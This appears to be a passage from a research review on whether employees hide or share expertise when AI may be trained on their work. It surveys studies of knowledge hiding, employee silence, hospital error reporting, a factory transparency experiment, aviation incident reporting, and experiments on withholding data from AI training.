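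### When sharing rises too

Liu, Gao and Yu found that employees who used more generative AI reported both hiding and sharing more knowledge, and that the link with sharing was substantially stronger. Their explanation is that using AI can make the same employee feel more capable, which encourages sharing, and easier to replace, which encourages hiding. Both processes were stronger in workplaces that employees saw as competitive. Hu, Gao and colleagues surveyed 364 employees about how AI adoption promotes knowledge sharing by giving people more opportunities to learn.

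People can hide more knowledge and also share more. Škerlavaj and colleagues pooled 14 samples that measured both behaviors and found a correlation of only −0.06. For example, an examiner might volunteer advice about most claims but play dumb when a colleague asks about the contractor she knows best.

Entering a correction in a log doesn't involve a request for particular knowledge, so in one respect it is more like sharing knowledge than like answering a colleague's question. An employer predicting what employees will log therefore has at least as much reason to look at the results on sharing, which are more encouraging, as at those on hiding. But using the sharing results also means assuming that people treat a log as they treat colleagues.

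### From colleagues to machines

That assumption seems reasonable. If the examiner tells a colleague about the drying equipment, he may enter the information in the log, and the model then learns it just as it would if she had entered it herself. A worker who wants to keep something from the AI may therefore have to keep it from her colleagues too.

But fear of AI could also bring colleagues together. Six examiners might discuss padded bills freely over lunch and agree never to mention them in the log. They would score low on Connelly's scale, even though the model would learn nothing about padded bills from them. If the insurer planned to keep only two of the six, each might instead hide her methods from the other five, yet correct every draft carefully because her supervisor counts the corrections. The examiners would then score high on the scale, even though the log was excellent.

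Arias-Pérez and Vélez-Jaramillo (2021), in *Understanding knowledge hiding under technological turbulence caused by artificial intelligence and robotics*, conclude that knowledge hiding in the digital age is above all a strategy to sabotage automation. Their statistical model relates the turbulence AI causes in the business environment to employees' awareness of AI as a threat to their jobs and to the three forms of hiding. Awareness accounted for almost all of the relationship between turbulence and hiding.

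This is evidence that employees who feel more threatened tend to hide more knowledge. It does not show that they hide it as a strategy against automation, because the model does not include whether they wanted the system to fail, whether the system needed the knowledge they hid, or whether any project suffered. The same correlations would appear if frightened employees hid knowledge to look better than their colleagues before a round of redundancies.

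Sinha's *Teaching the machine, replacing the human* proposes that an unclear AI strategy leads employees to hide knowledge because they feel threatened and think their employer has broken its promises. The paper presents a conceptual framework without new data, so it can't supply the missing evidence either.

### Why the surveys don't show cause

Almost all the data in these studies are employees' own accounts. People who hide knowledge have a reason to hide that they do, particularly if they suspect their employer will see their answers. Li and colleagues recruited companies through professional contacts and distributed their questionnaires with help from human resources departments. They used anonymous codes, but employees who distrust their employer might not have believed their answers were anonymous, and these employees may hide the most.

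Bias can also create a correlation between unrelated things. When the same person answers every question, her general habits, such as a tendency to agree with statements or a willingness to admit to unflattering things, affect all her answers. If such a habit accounts for 30% of the variation in scores on each of two scales, the scales will correlate at 0.30 even if their subjects are unrelated. That is as large as the correlation between job insecurity and hiding in Li and colleagues' data.

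Li and colleagues and the Shanghai researchers both checked for this with Harman's test, which measures how much of the variation in all the answers a single factor can explain. By convention, researchers worry if that share is more than 40%. It was 23% in Li and colleagues' study and 32% in the Shanghai study. But the habit in the example above could also account for less than 40%, so passing the test gives only limited reassurance.

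Spreading the questions over several weeks reduces the effect of passing moods on the answers. This is an improvement on most research on knowledge hiding, which, as *Trusted to share or tempted to hoard* points out, measures everything at one time. But how readily a person admits to faults probably won't change within a month, so it can still affect all of their answers.

Personality could also explain the link between fear of AI and knowledge hiding. Neuroticism correlated with hiding at 0.47 in the analysis by Škerlavaj and colleagues, and anxious people may well be more afraid of AI. If neuroticism correlated with that fear at 0.40 (an invented figure), it would produce a correlation of 0.19 between fear and hiding even if neither affected the other. That is larger than the entire effect Xu and Xue found, which was 0.13.

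The problem is worse for mediation models, in which one thing affects another through a third. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* argues that fear of AI lowers psychological availability, which then leads to hiding, but the researchers measured fear and availability in the same questionnaire. Exhausted people might instead find AI more threatening, and the three correlations would fit that order equally well. Xu and Xue measured broken promises and hiding together, so employees who already hid knowledge could have reported broken promises to justify it.

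In these two studies and Li and colleagues' study, the researchers measured hiding only in the last wave, so we don't know how much the same people hid before they became afraid of AI or started working with it. Measuring hiding at the start as well would show whether it increased. To separate the effect of fearing AI from the effects of whatever accompanies that fear, researchers would need to change what some employees believe about AI and compare them with employees whose beliefs they left alone.

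### Commercial polls

Commercial polls produce more striking numbers with less supporting evidence. The technology company Adaptavist reports that 35% of knowledge workers hold back what they know to protect their jobs. Adaptavist sells software and consulting meant to improve how people work together, so it benefits if employers believe that hoarding is widespread. That is a reason to want more detail than a headline percentage, though the figure may still be accurate.

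The 35% figure would be hard to interpret even if it were accurate. It includes both people who once kept a spreadsheet to themselves and people who refuse every request. People also guarded their expertise long before AI, and without an earlier figure from similar workers, there is no way to tell how much AI has increased the withholding.

Polls about sabotage, such as the one from the wellbeing company TELUS Health, are also hard to interpret because respondents may use the word for entering false data, ignoring a new tool or complaining about it in meetings. Only entering false data puts errors into a training set, and none of the three is the same as withholding a correction.

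### Workers who conceal their own use of AI

Employees also hide their use of AI. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a report by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. They found that 57% of employees who used AI at work had hidden it and presented AI-generated work as their own. In the 2024 *Work Trend Index* from Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53% worried that using it for such tasks made them look replaceable.

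The KPMG and Microsoft surveys are also self-reports, and both companies sell AI products or advice. Still, the surveys are more relevant here than the hiding scales because they concern something that supervisors of AI need to know. The fear of looking replaceable also fits the view of AI as a rival. Other employees may keep quiet because they fear discipline for breaking a rule about which tools they can use.

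Suppose the examiner pastes a difficult claim into a chatbot on her phone and copies its answer into the insurer's system. Her supervisor will review the decision as her own work and may not look for mistakes typical of chatbots. If he uses her decisions to check the claims model, he will be comparing one AI system with another. When the company retrains the model on the log, it will treat the chatbot's answer as the judgement of an examiner with twenty years' experience.

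## Field studies of employee silence and unreported errors

An insurer that relies on its examiners to report claims a model wrongly refused is asking them to take bad news to a supervisor. Researchers have studied for decades how readily employees do this, almost always with human supervisors and no AI involved. In hospitals and factories, they have also compared what workers told managers with separate evidence of what happened, a check that questionnaires on knowledge hiding can't provide.

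### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in a part-time MBA program at a large urban university. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point said nothing to a boss about an issue they thought important. Only about half generally felt comfortable raising concerns where they worked.

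The most common subject people kept quiet about was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 mentioned. Another 14 had kept quiet about problems in how the organisation worked, or about ideas for improving it. A man at a non-profit said staff generally didn't tell project directors about "holes in the research process". An examiner who noticed a run of bad refusals and didn't report it would be doing much the same thing.

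Twelve people feared being labeled, for example as a "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven worried about damaging relationships they needed for their work, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, nine feared punishment such as losing a promotion, and eight didn't want to hurt someone else. Many gave more than one reason. The order means very little, since each reason is only one person apart from the next.

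The 85% figure also needs care because it counts anyone who had kept quiet even once, and the interviewees had volunteered for a study they knew was about speaking to superiors. But 26 of the 34 gave some evidence that their colleagues knew about the same problem and were keeping quiet too. If that is typical, a manager can't make up for one employee's silence by asking a colleague.

### Silence as a property of organisations

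In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used the title phrase to mean the widespread withholding of information about potential problems. They wanted to explain why most people in some organisations keep quiet, rather than why a particular employee does.

Morrison and Milliken trace employee silence to managers, an account they also give in a shorter article, *Sounds of Silence*. Many managers fear criticism, especially from subordinates. Some also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, or that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Managers like this make decisions without consulting anyone and react badly to unwelcome news. Employees talk to each other about what they've seen and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

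That conclusion may be exaggerated, because much of the evidence for it is second-hand. If someone criticises a policy and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two events even if they were unrelated. Managers may take the silence for agreement. At the insurer, executives who hear no complaints about the claims model could assume the examiners are happy with it and have even less reason to ask.

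Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, found that employees also censor themselves by rules they take for granted. From interviews at a large corporation and later surveys, they identified five such beliefs:

- Whoever created a process will take offence at suggestions for changing it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you raise a problem.
- You shouldn't raise problems in front of your boss's superiors.
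- You should take an idea to your boss in private before mentioning it in public.
- Pointing out problems will harm your career.

These beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other known influences. An examiner who holds the second belief might say nothing about a contractor she suspects of padding his bills, even if no manager has threatened her, because she has only a hunch from twenty years of reading bills.

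Knoll, Neves and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations to test how far co-workers share these beliefs (*A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*). Roughly a quarter of the variation lay between teams, so teams develop rules of their own, but people within a team still differ a great deal.

Teams that saw their manager as open to suggestions reported much less silence from resignation (a correlation of −0.78) and somewhat less silence from fear (−0.53). Adding the unspoken beliefs to a statistical model that already included the manager's openness and the organisation's climate raised the share of the variation in fearful silence that the model explained from 12% to 27%. A manager who starts listening may therefore persuade people that speaking up is worthwhile before persuading them that it is safe. These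 findings are only correlational, and the employees rated everything themselves, including their own silence.

### Why good hospital units reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher at Harvard, expected well-led hospital units to make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 study of eight randomly chosen units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. Staff separately rated their nurse manager and unit.

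Detected error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days, and better units had higher rates. The rates correlated at 0.74 with how well the nurse manager coached staff and at 0.76 with how well staff thought their unit performed. Differences in how ill patients were didn't explain this.

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better units were more willing to report their errors. A second researcher, who hadn't seen the error counts, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, whereas a nurse in a punitive unit said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

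Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had found them. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated at 0.79 with the manager's coaching. Errors that also appeared in the charts, where a nurse's willingness to report them should matter less, correlated at only 0.31. With eight units, the difference could be chance. But harmful drug reactions that involved no human error showed no relationship with leadership, as one would expect if leaders mainly affect how willing people are to admit mistakes.

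Suppose one ward makes 10 errors in a month and reports 8, while another makes 20 and reports 2. An administrator who sees only the reports will praise the second ward and investigate the first. If the first ward's staff notice, they will probably report less next month. Edmondson pointed out that her data couldn't separate the errors people made from errors anyone detected, so nobody knows whether her open units were also safer.

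Comparisons with patients' records suggest that hospitals' voluntary reports leave out much of the harm caused by medical care. Classen and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*, examined 795 records from three American hospitals. Reviewers searched the records for clues to harm, such as a dose of an antidote, and read further wherever they found one. The study's detection methods together found 393 cases of harm. The record reviewers found 354 of these, and the hospitals' voluntary reports contained 4.

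Much of this gap may exist because staff don't recognise events as reportable, rather than because they are afraid. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department, estimated that reporting systems captured about 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital. Administrators thought that staff hadn't realised the event was reportable in 62% of all cases, and that in another 25% staff would normally have reported it but didn't. Administrators may have underestimated fear, since they are perhaps the last people staff would tell about it. Still, promising not to punish staff won't get them to report events they don't recognise as reportable.

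A low override rate at the insurer is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the model is better, that the examiners are withholding corrections, or that they don't know anyone wants to hear about small mistakes.

### The factory curtain

Workers also hide things they do well. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, studied a Chinese factory that was then the world's second-largest maker of mobile phones, where managers could see clearly across floors as long as several football fields. Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary workers for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

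The other workers taught the students faster ways of doing their jobs, and taught them to stop using them when a manager came near. For one task, the official method was to stick a bar-code label on each metal cover by hand and scan the finished boards later. The workers instead scanned the labels while they were still on the roll, which one student thought was far easier. Lines slowed down when managers were watching, and the suggestion boxes were empty. On one line, the worker who filled in the hourly output board wrote 240 whatever the real number was, because managers came over to complain when the number missed the target.

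Financial self-interest doesn't easily explain this. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so the firm had no piece rate to cut, although management did keep raising its targets. They told the students that managers didn't understand the work and that explaining a better method wasn't worth the trouble. A woman who had worked there for nine years said, "We don't have the kind of data they want." Her remark is very close to the rule about solid data that Detert and Edmondson found in an American-led study of corporate employees.

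Bernstein based the experiment on an idea that one of the workers had suggested to a student. He chose two of 16 similar production lines at random and hung a curtain around each. Each line ran a day and a night shift, so he had 4 curtained line-shifts and 28 for comparison. The curtains stayed up for five months.

| Average defect-free units per hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216 | 240 |
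| Other lines | 219 | 218 |

The curtained lines gained about 25 units an hour relative to the others, or nearly 12%. The gain fell to roughly 15 to 17 units when Bernstein adjusted for lasting differences between individual lines. Output also rose on the night shift, which believed the curtain was for the day shift, and this suggests that workers weren't producing more simply because they knew they were in a study.

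In interviews, workers credited the rise in output about equally to three changes. They could fix temporary problems without an outsider objecting, they could try out new ideas before having to defend them, and they lost less time to interruptions and to putting on a show for visitors. That workers stopped hiding better methods is therefore not the full explanation. Nobody measured the three changes separately. The experiment covered only two physical lines in one factory, and Bernstein had no chance to remove the curtains and see whether output fell again.

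Managers could still walk in, and the factory's computers still recorded every unit. About a month later, analysts noticed the higher output, and people went behind the curtain to find out why. So the privacy helped the workers develop methods that management later saw. But the workers also put the true count on screens inside the curtain and moved the output board outside, where it still showed smooth, invented numbers.

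An AI system trained on video of the open factory floor would have learned the slower, official methods whenever the workers were performing for observers, and one trained on the output board would have learned that a line makes almost exactly what its managers ask for. *Making Transparency Transparent*, Bernstein's review of research on observation at work, describes a shift from people watching technology to technology watching people. That shift would make hiding harder for the factory workers, who used their faster methods most of the time and dropped them only when they saw a manager coming. With a camera always present, they would have to work slowly all day or let it record what they knew.

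### What gets people to report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't receive the warning.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots had reason not to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job of collecting reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports.

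Pilots also get limited immunity. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find that she broke it but won't fine her or suspend her licence. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. These limits answer the common objection that non-punitive policies excuse recklessness.

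NASA received a few hundred reports a month at first and now receives several thousand. Much of the growth came from airlines, which later set up their own reporting programmes and began forwarding reports to NASA, so immunity doesn't explain all of it. NASA warns that because people choose whether to report, its numbers don't show how often any kind of incident happens.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an industry group called the Global Aviation Information Network, records that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes can't have become sixty times as common in that time, so nearly all of the increase must have come from controllers reporting more of them. But the law also made it an offence not to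 report an incident, so we can't tell from these figures whether the protection or the obligation to report mattered more.

Both cases are evidence that people will disclose mistakes when the rules change. Neither proves that the extra reports prevented accidents, because aviation has become safer for many other reasons too. The hospital evidence that non-punitive management encourages disclosure is weaker. The manager of Edmondson's most open unit called a non-punitive environment essential, but nobody assigned managers to units at random, and candid nurses may have chosen to work for her.

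### Which motives carry over to AI

All of these people were deciding what to tell other people. Morrison reviewed 158 more recent papers in 2022 and defined speaking up as informal, optional communication to someone higher in the organisation, meant to improve something. An examiner who tells her supervisor about bad refusals fits that definition, but her entries in a correction log don't fit it well because they are a formal part of her job and go to a database.

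Fear of punishment should carry over to an AI system if managers can read its records. The fear may even be stronger, because a log keeps the examiner's name, the time and every draft she approved, whereas a supervisor can forget a remark in the corridor. Under NASA's solution, somebody outside management would collect the corrections and remove the names. That works better for thousands of pilots than for six examiners, whose colleagues would recognise the drying-equipment rule and know who wrote it.

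The feeling that speaking up is futile probably also keeps people from correcting AI systems. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies, including a laboratory experiment, in which a feeling of powerlessness played a key part in silence. An examiner who corrects a model may wait months for the next retraining and never learn whether her correction made a difference. If SIOP is right that apathy may silence more people than fear does, futility could be a more common problem than fear. It may also be easier to fix, because the insurer could show her the next claim that the model got right because of her correction.

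Embarrassment is less likely to stop an employee from writing a concern in a log than from raising it in person. Being scorned for a half-formed idea and getting a reputation for being difficult were among the most common worries in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues. Without an audience, she might enter a hunch that she would never raise in a meeting. That advantage disappears if she expects her manager to read the entry, particularly if he chose the model and takes every correction as a criticism.

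The effect of loyalty is harder to predict. Few examiners will keep quiet out of loyalty to a claims model, but they may still do so to protect a colleague who approved its draft. The taken-for-granted rules might or might not carry over to software. Because people apply them without much thought, an examiner might hold back a correction she has no data to prove, even though the software doesn't require proof. Or the rules might apply only to bosses, in which case she would correct a machine more freely than she would correct a person.

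## Experiments on giving expertise and behaviour to AI training

The employees in those studies were withholding information from other people. Three teams have run experiments in which some randomly chosen participants were told that AI systems could use what they provided. Cullen and colleagues told some workers how AI systems learn from records of work, then asked for their data. Song and colleagues asked professionals to share their know-how with either AI systems or other people. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis observed people who thought they were teaching an AI to bargain as they bargained over money.

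### What workers think they could hold back

In early 2025, Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, about knowledge that wasn't written down and that their employer might lose if they left. In areas such as dealing with clients, managing projects and analysing data, more than 80% said they had at least some, and at least 40% said they had a lot. About 60% had work-related information in personal emails or chats, and about as many had some in the history of a personal AI account.

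Workers may overestimate how much their employers would miss them. An examiner who wrongly thinks she is irreplaceable has the same reason to withhold her rules as one who is right. But withholding them doesn't deprive an AI of anything if the firm already knows them.

Most respondents thought their employer was already recording them. While 82% said it tracked their productivity and 70% said it monitored their communications, only 26% said it recorded their screens. They also thought they could control much of what was recorded. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they could document their work more or less carefully, move conversations on or off monitored channels such as Slack, or change how they took part in monitored work. Workers in general may have less control, because 72% of the 2025 sample managed somebody, and a manager can take a conversation into the corridor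 more easily than a call-centre worker can leave a recorded line.

Few of them knew why the records might matter to an AI, and 9.5% correctly answered all three questions about the importance of human-made data in building AI systems. The economic models predict that workers who don't know how important this data is will reveal everything, so telling some of them would test the prediction.

### Two videos about AI at work

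Each worker watched one of two animated videos, both about two minutes long. Both showed AI systems helping with difficult customers, filing expense reports and making slides for consultants, and warned that AI might be able to do some of the viewer's work. Only one explained that the systems learn these skills by studying recordings of the best customer-service workers, copying the mouse clicks of somebody filing an expense report, and picking up a particular consultant's style from her slides.

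Both groups heard that AI could do some of their work, so general anxiety about AI can't easily explain a difference between them. Only one group heard that employers can use records of their work to build AI systems, so the difference has to come from that.

The March 2026 version of the study had 971 participants, again from Prolific. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the training video now also told viewers that their own survey responses could train AI. The researchers then offered participants a $10 bonus for data from surveys they had already taken. Of those who had seen the training video, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. With about 485 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 6 percentage points, so a gap of 16 is solid evidence that the video changed people's behaviour. Viewers were also less willing to take future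 surveys at their usual pay.

Survey data is relevant to a study about jobs because answering surveys is paid work for people on Prolific. Some companies are building AI systems that imitate survey respondents, so people who sell their answers may be helping to train a competitor. Refusing also meant giving up $10, which makes the participants' decisions more convincing than answers to a hypothetical question.

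About 59% of the workers who saw the video still sold their data, though. A quarter of the other group refused without being warned, so most of the refusals among the informed workers would probably have happened anyway.

The experiment also doesn't fully show why people refused to sell their data. A video about employers recording calls and screens could make people worry about privacy as well as competition, and their old survey answers may include things they don't want to share with anyone. Researchers could tell these motives apart by offering to buy the same data for an AI that will never answer surveys. People who feared only competition should then sell, while people who cared about privacy should still refuse.

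### Weaker results in the first draft

In a September 2025 draft covering the 1,039 workers, Cullen and colleagues reported a much smaller effect on a similar question. They asked the workers for permission to use that day's survey answers to develop AI models. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced agreement by about 3%, which was borderline statistically significant.

The two versions asked for different things, which may explain much of the 16-point gap. Giving up the answers to one survey reveals less than selling data from earlier ones, and the $10 offer may have led people to think their data was worth something. The later video also mentioned the viewers' own survey responses, while the earlier script's examples came from office work. If these details matter so much, the gap is a poor guide to how many workers would refuse in any particular workplace.

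In a separate set of questions in the draft, workers said how willing they were to record a demonstration of their skills for their employer, document their work in detail, or accept more monitoring. Those with work-related information in personal messages or AI accounts also said whether they would share any of it. An index of their unwillingness was 35% higher among workers who had seen the training video. This is a relative increase, so an unwillingness rate of 20% without the video (an invented figure) would become 27% with it. Workers also lost nothing by saying they were unwilling.

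Cullen and colleagues then asked workers to imagine that their employer was monitoring them, and to say whether they would work more slowly, do worse work, or use official channels and shared folders less. These questions come closest to the covert behaviour in the economic models, but they produced some of the weakest evidence. The index rose by 19%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

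Another question tested whether competition weakens workers' resolve. The researchers asked how much participants would charge for a 100-minute survey to develop an AI model that could reflect their background and preferences. Those who had seen the training video asked for $13 more than the others, or 25%. Among participants who had read a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high, the difference was only $4, or 10%. Judging by these percentages, the reminder also lowered the price among workers who hadn't seen the training video, from about $52 to about $40.

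That is what one would expect if workers see little point in holding out when others will supply the same thing. But the $13 difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only a hint. The draft's abstract said that workers "rationally withhold expertise". In the abstract for a March 2026 seminar, Cullen and colleagues made the more modest claim that workers believe they have valuable knowledge and a lot of flexibility over how much of it to share.

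### Sharing with people or with AI systems

The videos can't show whether people would have refused to give the same data to other people. Song and colleagues made that comparison in June and July 2026 with their 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales or management.

Each participant did a simulated task from their own field. In the sales version, a customer wanted a bigger discount than the participant had authority to approve, and agreeing might set a precedent for other accounts. In the human-resources version, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked the participant not to file the complaint. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then explained it to two coworkers played by a language model. The model turned these responses into about 15 reusable pieces of knowledge, which participants checked and could correct.

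The researchers then asked participants to imagine that their organisation wanted to add the material to a shared repository. They told half of the participants that AI systems would reuse it and the other half that human professionals would. Afterwards, participants faced the same choice about a repository that the researchers described as real and publicly accessible.

| Share who agreed to release | To AI systems (30 people) | To human professionals (31 people) |
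|---|---|---|
| Anything, to the organisation | 76.7% | 96.8% |
| Anything, to the public repository | 60.0% | 90.3% |
| Written reasoning, to the organisation | 66.7% | 87.1% |
| Written reasoning, to the public repository | 43.3% | 83.9% |
| Task output, to the public repository | 40.0% | 77.4% |
| Decision rationales, to the public repository | 43.3% | 74.2% |

The gap in the first row comes from very few people. Seven refused to share with AI systems and one refused to share with humans. If the recipient made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. If one of the seven had agreed, the figure would have been 5.3%, above the threshold.

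The decision about the public repository is stronger evidence. Twelve people refused to share with AI systems and three refused to share with humans, a gap that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Participants also had more reason to take this decision seriously, because they thought their material would be published.

Song and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the six types of material for the organisation's repository. The largest gap was in written reasoning. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a large difference, so these results don't mean that workers treat every type of material alike. For the public repository, the three types in the table did differ significantly.

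Most of those differences come from people who refused to share anything. Participants released an average of 2.6 of the six types to AI systems and 4.35 to humans, but among those who agreed to share something, the averages were much closer, at about 4.3 and 4.8. People who agreed to the organisation's request were less willing to release their conversations than any other type, whether the recipient was an AI or a human. They described conversations as personal or easy to misread, which would also be reasons to withhold them from humans.

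### The reasons they gave

Participants sharing knowledge with AI systems saw a greater risk of losing the influence that comes from being an expert than those sharing with humans did (4.07 against 3.10 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also expected less control over how others would interpret their knowledge (4.70 against 3.94). In their written answers, five of the 30 participants sharing with AI systems worried about being replaced, compared with one of the 31 sharing with humans.

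These answers fit the view of AI as a rival, but the ratings of whether sharing would make expertise less unique don't. People who hold back expertise to keep it scarce should worry about that risk, yet participants rated it almost the same for AI systems (3.77) as for humans (3.90).

Some participants also doubted that AI could handle nuance. People in both groups worried about losing context, but those sharing with humans mostly thought the reader might lack some background, which they could fix by writing more. Writing more wouldn't resolve doubts about whether AI could use that background.

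The written answers also suggest that people had less reason to agree to share with AI. Sixteen of the 31 people sharing with humans mentioned the benefit to others, compared with eight of the 30 sharing with AI systems. One salesperson was happy to give pointers to another negotiator and saw "no reason to gatekeep". People can therefore share less with AI even if they aren't afraid of it, because helping a person feels more worthwhile than adding to a machine's instructions.

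The phrase "AI systems" could also have meant different things to different participants. A colleague might use someone's advice a few times a year, whereas software could apply it thousands of times a day without asking. Song and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether participants objected to AI itself or to the scale and independence they associated with it. Most participants already used AI often at work and thought fairly well of it, so people who avoid it might be more reluctant.

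### What people say would change their minds

Song and colleagues asked participants how seven conditions would affect their willingness to share, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing. On average, both groups said every condition would make them more willing.

The groups differed most on credit. Being credited whenever someone reused their knowledge scored 6.07 among people sharing with AI systems and 4.97 among people sharing with humans. Control, meaning the ability to correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution later, scored 6.03 and 5.26. The groups did not differ significantly on the remaining conditions, which were consent for particular users and purposes, payment, expert oversight of high-stakes uses, a ban on using contributions to evaluate performance, and a ban on using them to replace workers.

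Surprisingly, people sharing with AI didn't rate protection from replacement as more important than the other group did. But when participants named the safeguard they cared about most in their own words, eight people in the AI group mentioned their employment, compared with one in the other group. The rating question may have prompted people to think about replacement when they hadn't considered it before, since a firm can also use shared know-how to train a cheaper human.

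In their written answers, people explained what they meant by control. Those sharing with humans wanted to review the material first and know how the organisation would protect it. Some of those sharing with AI also wanted to be notified whenever somebody used their contribution and to be able to revoke permission at any time. An employer can meet these requests if its AI system only looks the material up, but cannot easily do so after training a model on it.

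Credit is also more complicated than the ratings suggest. Some participants wanted to remain anonymous, and one feared that publicising workplace situations would cause "a lot of internal drama". An insurer could pay the examiner who supplied a useful rule without identifying her to her colleagues, but somebody would still have to record that the rule was hers.

In the 2025 draft, Cullen and colleagues asked the workers who had seen the training video what they thought of rules for work data. About 70% liked the idea of deciding whether their employer could use their data and at what price. But 69% wouldn't accept any pay cut in return for a policy they supported, and only about one in ten would give up at least a tenth of their pay for individual ownership. People may like a right without valuing it highly, or they may think they shouldn't have to pay for it.

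Nobody has tested whether any of these conditions would lead more people to share. Most of the people who rated them in the AI group had already agreed to share, so the averages mainly reflect people who didn't need persuading. An experiment could randomly offer some participants credit or a right of withdrawal and test whether fewer of them refuse.

### Open refusal and hiding at work

Participants in both studies could refuse. They lost $10 at most, and no supervisor found out. Few workers have that option. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in which 75% of American firms said they used surveillance tools to collect data on workers, and 90% of those firms said workers couldn't opt out.

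So an examiner who wants to refuse but can't has to either cooperate or hide what she knows. Hiding takes effort, feels dishonest to many people, and could get her fired if her employer notices. Many of the 41% who turned down $10 might cooperate under those conditions. But an examiner has much more to lose from an AI that handles claims than a survey-taker has from one that answers surveys, so some people who sold their survey data might hide their expertise at work. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Song and colleagues suspect that being in a paid study made their participants more willing to share than they would be at work.

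Open refusal also damages the data in a different way. When somebody refuses, engineers know whose data is missing, even if the people who remain aren't typical. But if the examiner approves a bad draft to protect her rule, the log looks complete even though her correction is missing.

The professionals in the simulated tasks had little reason to hide anything in this way. Most thought the study was about how people handle work problems, and the request to share came only after they had written everything down. About a quarter of each group deleted something from the summary of their knowledge, but they also did this before the request. To test for covert hiding, researchers would have to tell people in advance that an AI will learn from their work, then look for changes in the work itself.

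### Giving up money to teach an AI fairness

The Washington University researchers have run that kind of test with bargaining instead of expertise, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, even though they would get more money by accepting any offer above zero.

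*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) analysed the choices of 213 people who each responded to 24 offers to split $10. Half the offers came from another person and half from an AI, and each gave the participant between $1 and $6. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam reminded them of this during the game. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

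People who thought they were training the AI rejected more unfair offers ($3 or less) than everyone else did, but they treated fair offers the same. It made no difference whether an offer came from a person or the AI, so they weren't simply punishing a machine.

Participants might have rejected more unfair offers to earn more later, since a fairer AI would make them better offers in the next session, where bonuses were three times as large. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment and told some participants that only other people would face the AI they trained. These participants still rejected more unfair offers, so at least some people seem to have been willing to lose money to make an AI treat strangers fairly.

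Participants didn't lose much, however. The researchers paid each participant 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 therefore cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or well under a cent on average. If each amount came up equally often, somebody who rejected every unfair offer would have given up about 5 cents. The finding shows that people care about what an AI learns from them, but it doesn't show how much they would sacrifice for it.

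The result held up in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). When people who had trained the AI played again and were told that their choices would no longer train anything, they still rejected more unfair offers than people who had never trained it.

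People kept behaving differently after the training stopped, which suggests that teaching the AI had become a habit or had changed what they thought was acceptable. If they had only been calculating how best to influence the AI, they should have gone back to normal. A worker's choices after training ends may therefore not show how she behaved before it began, so a researcher who wants to measure how much AI training altered her behaviour needs records from before she heard about the AI.

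In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) used three more experiments to study how much people deliberate over these choices. They contrast an intuitive response to social norms with a deliberate attempt to gain more money. Employers would need to respond to these differently, because changing the rewards could influence a worker who is calculating her own advantage but might do little to change an intuitive reaction.

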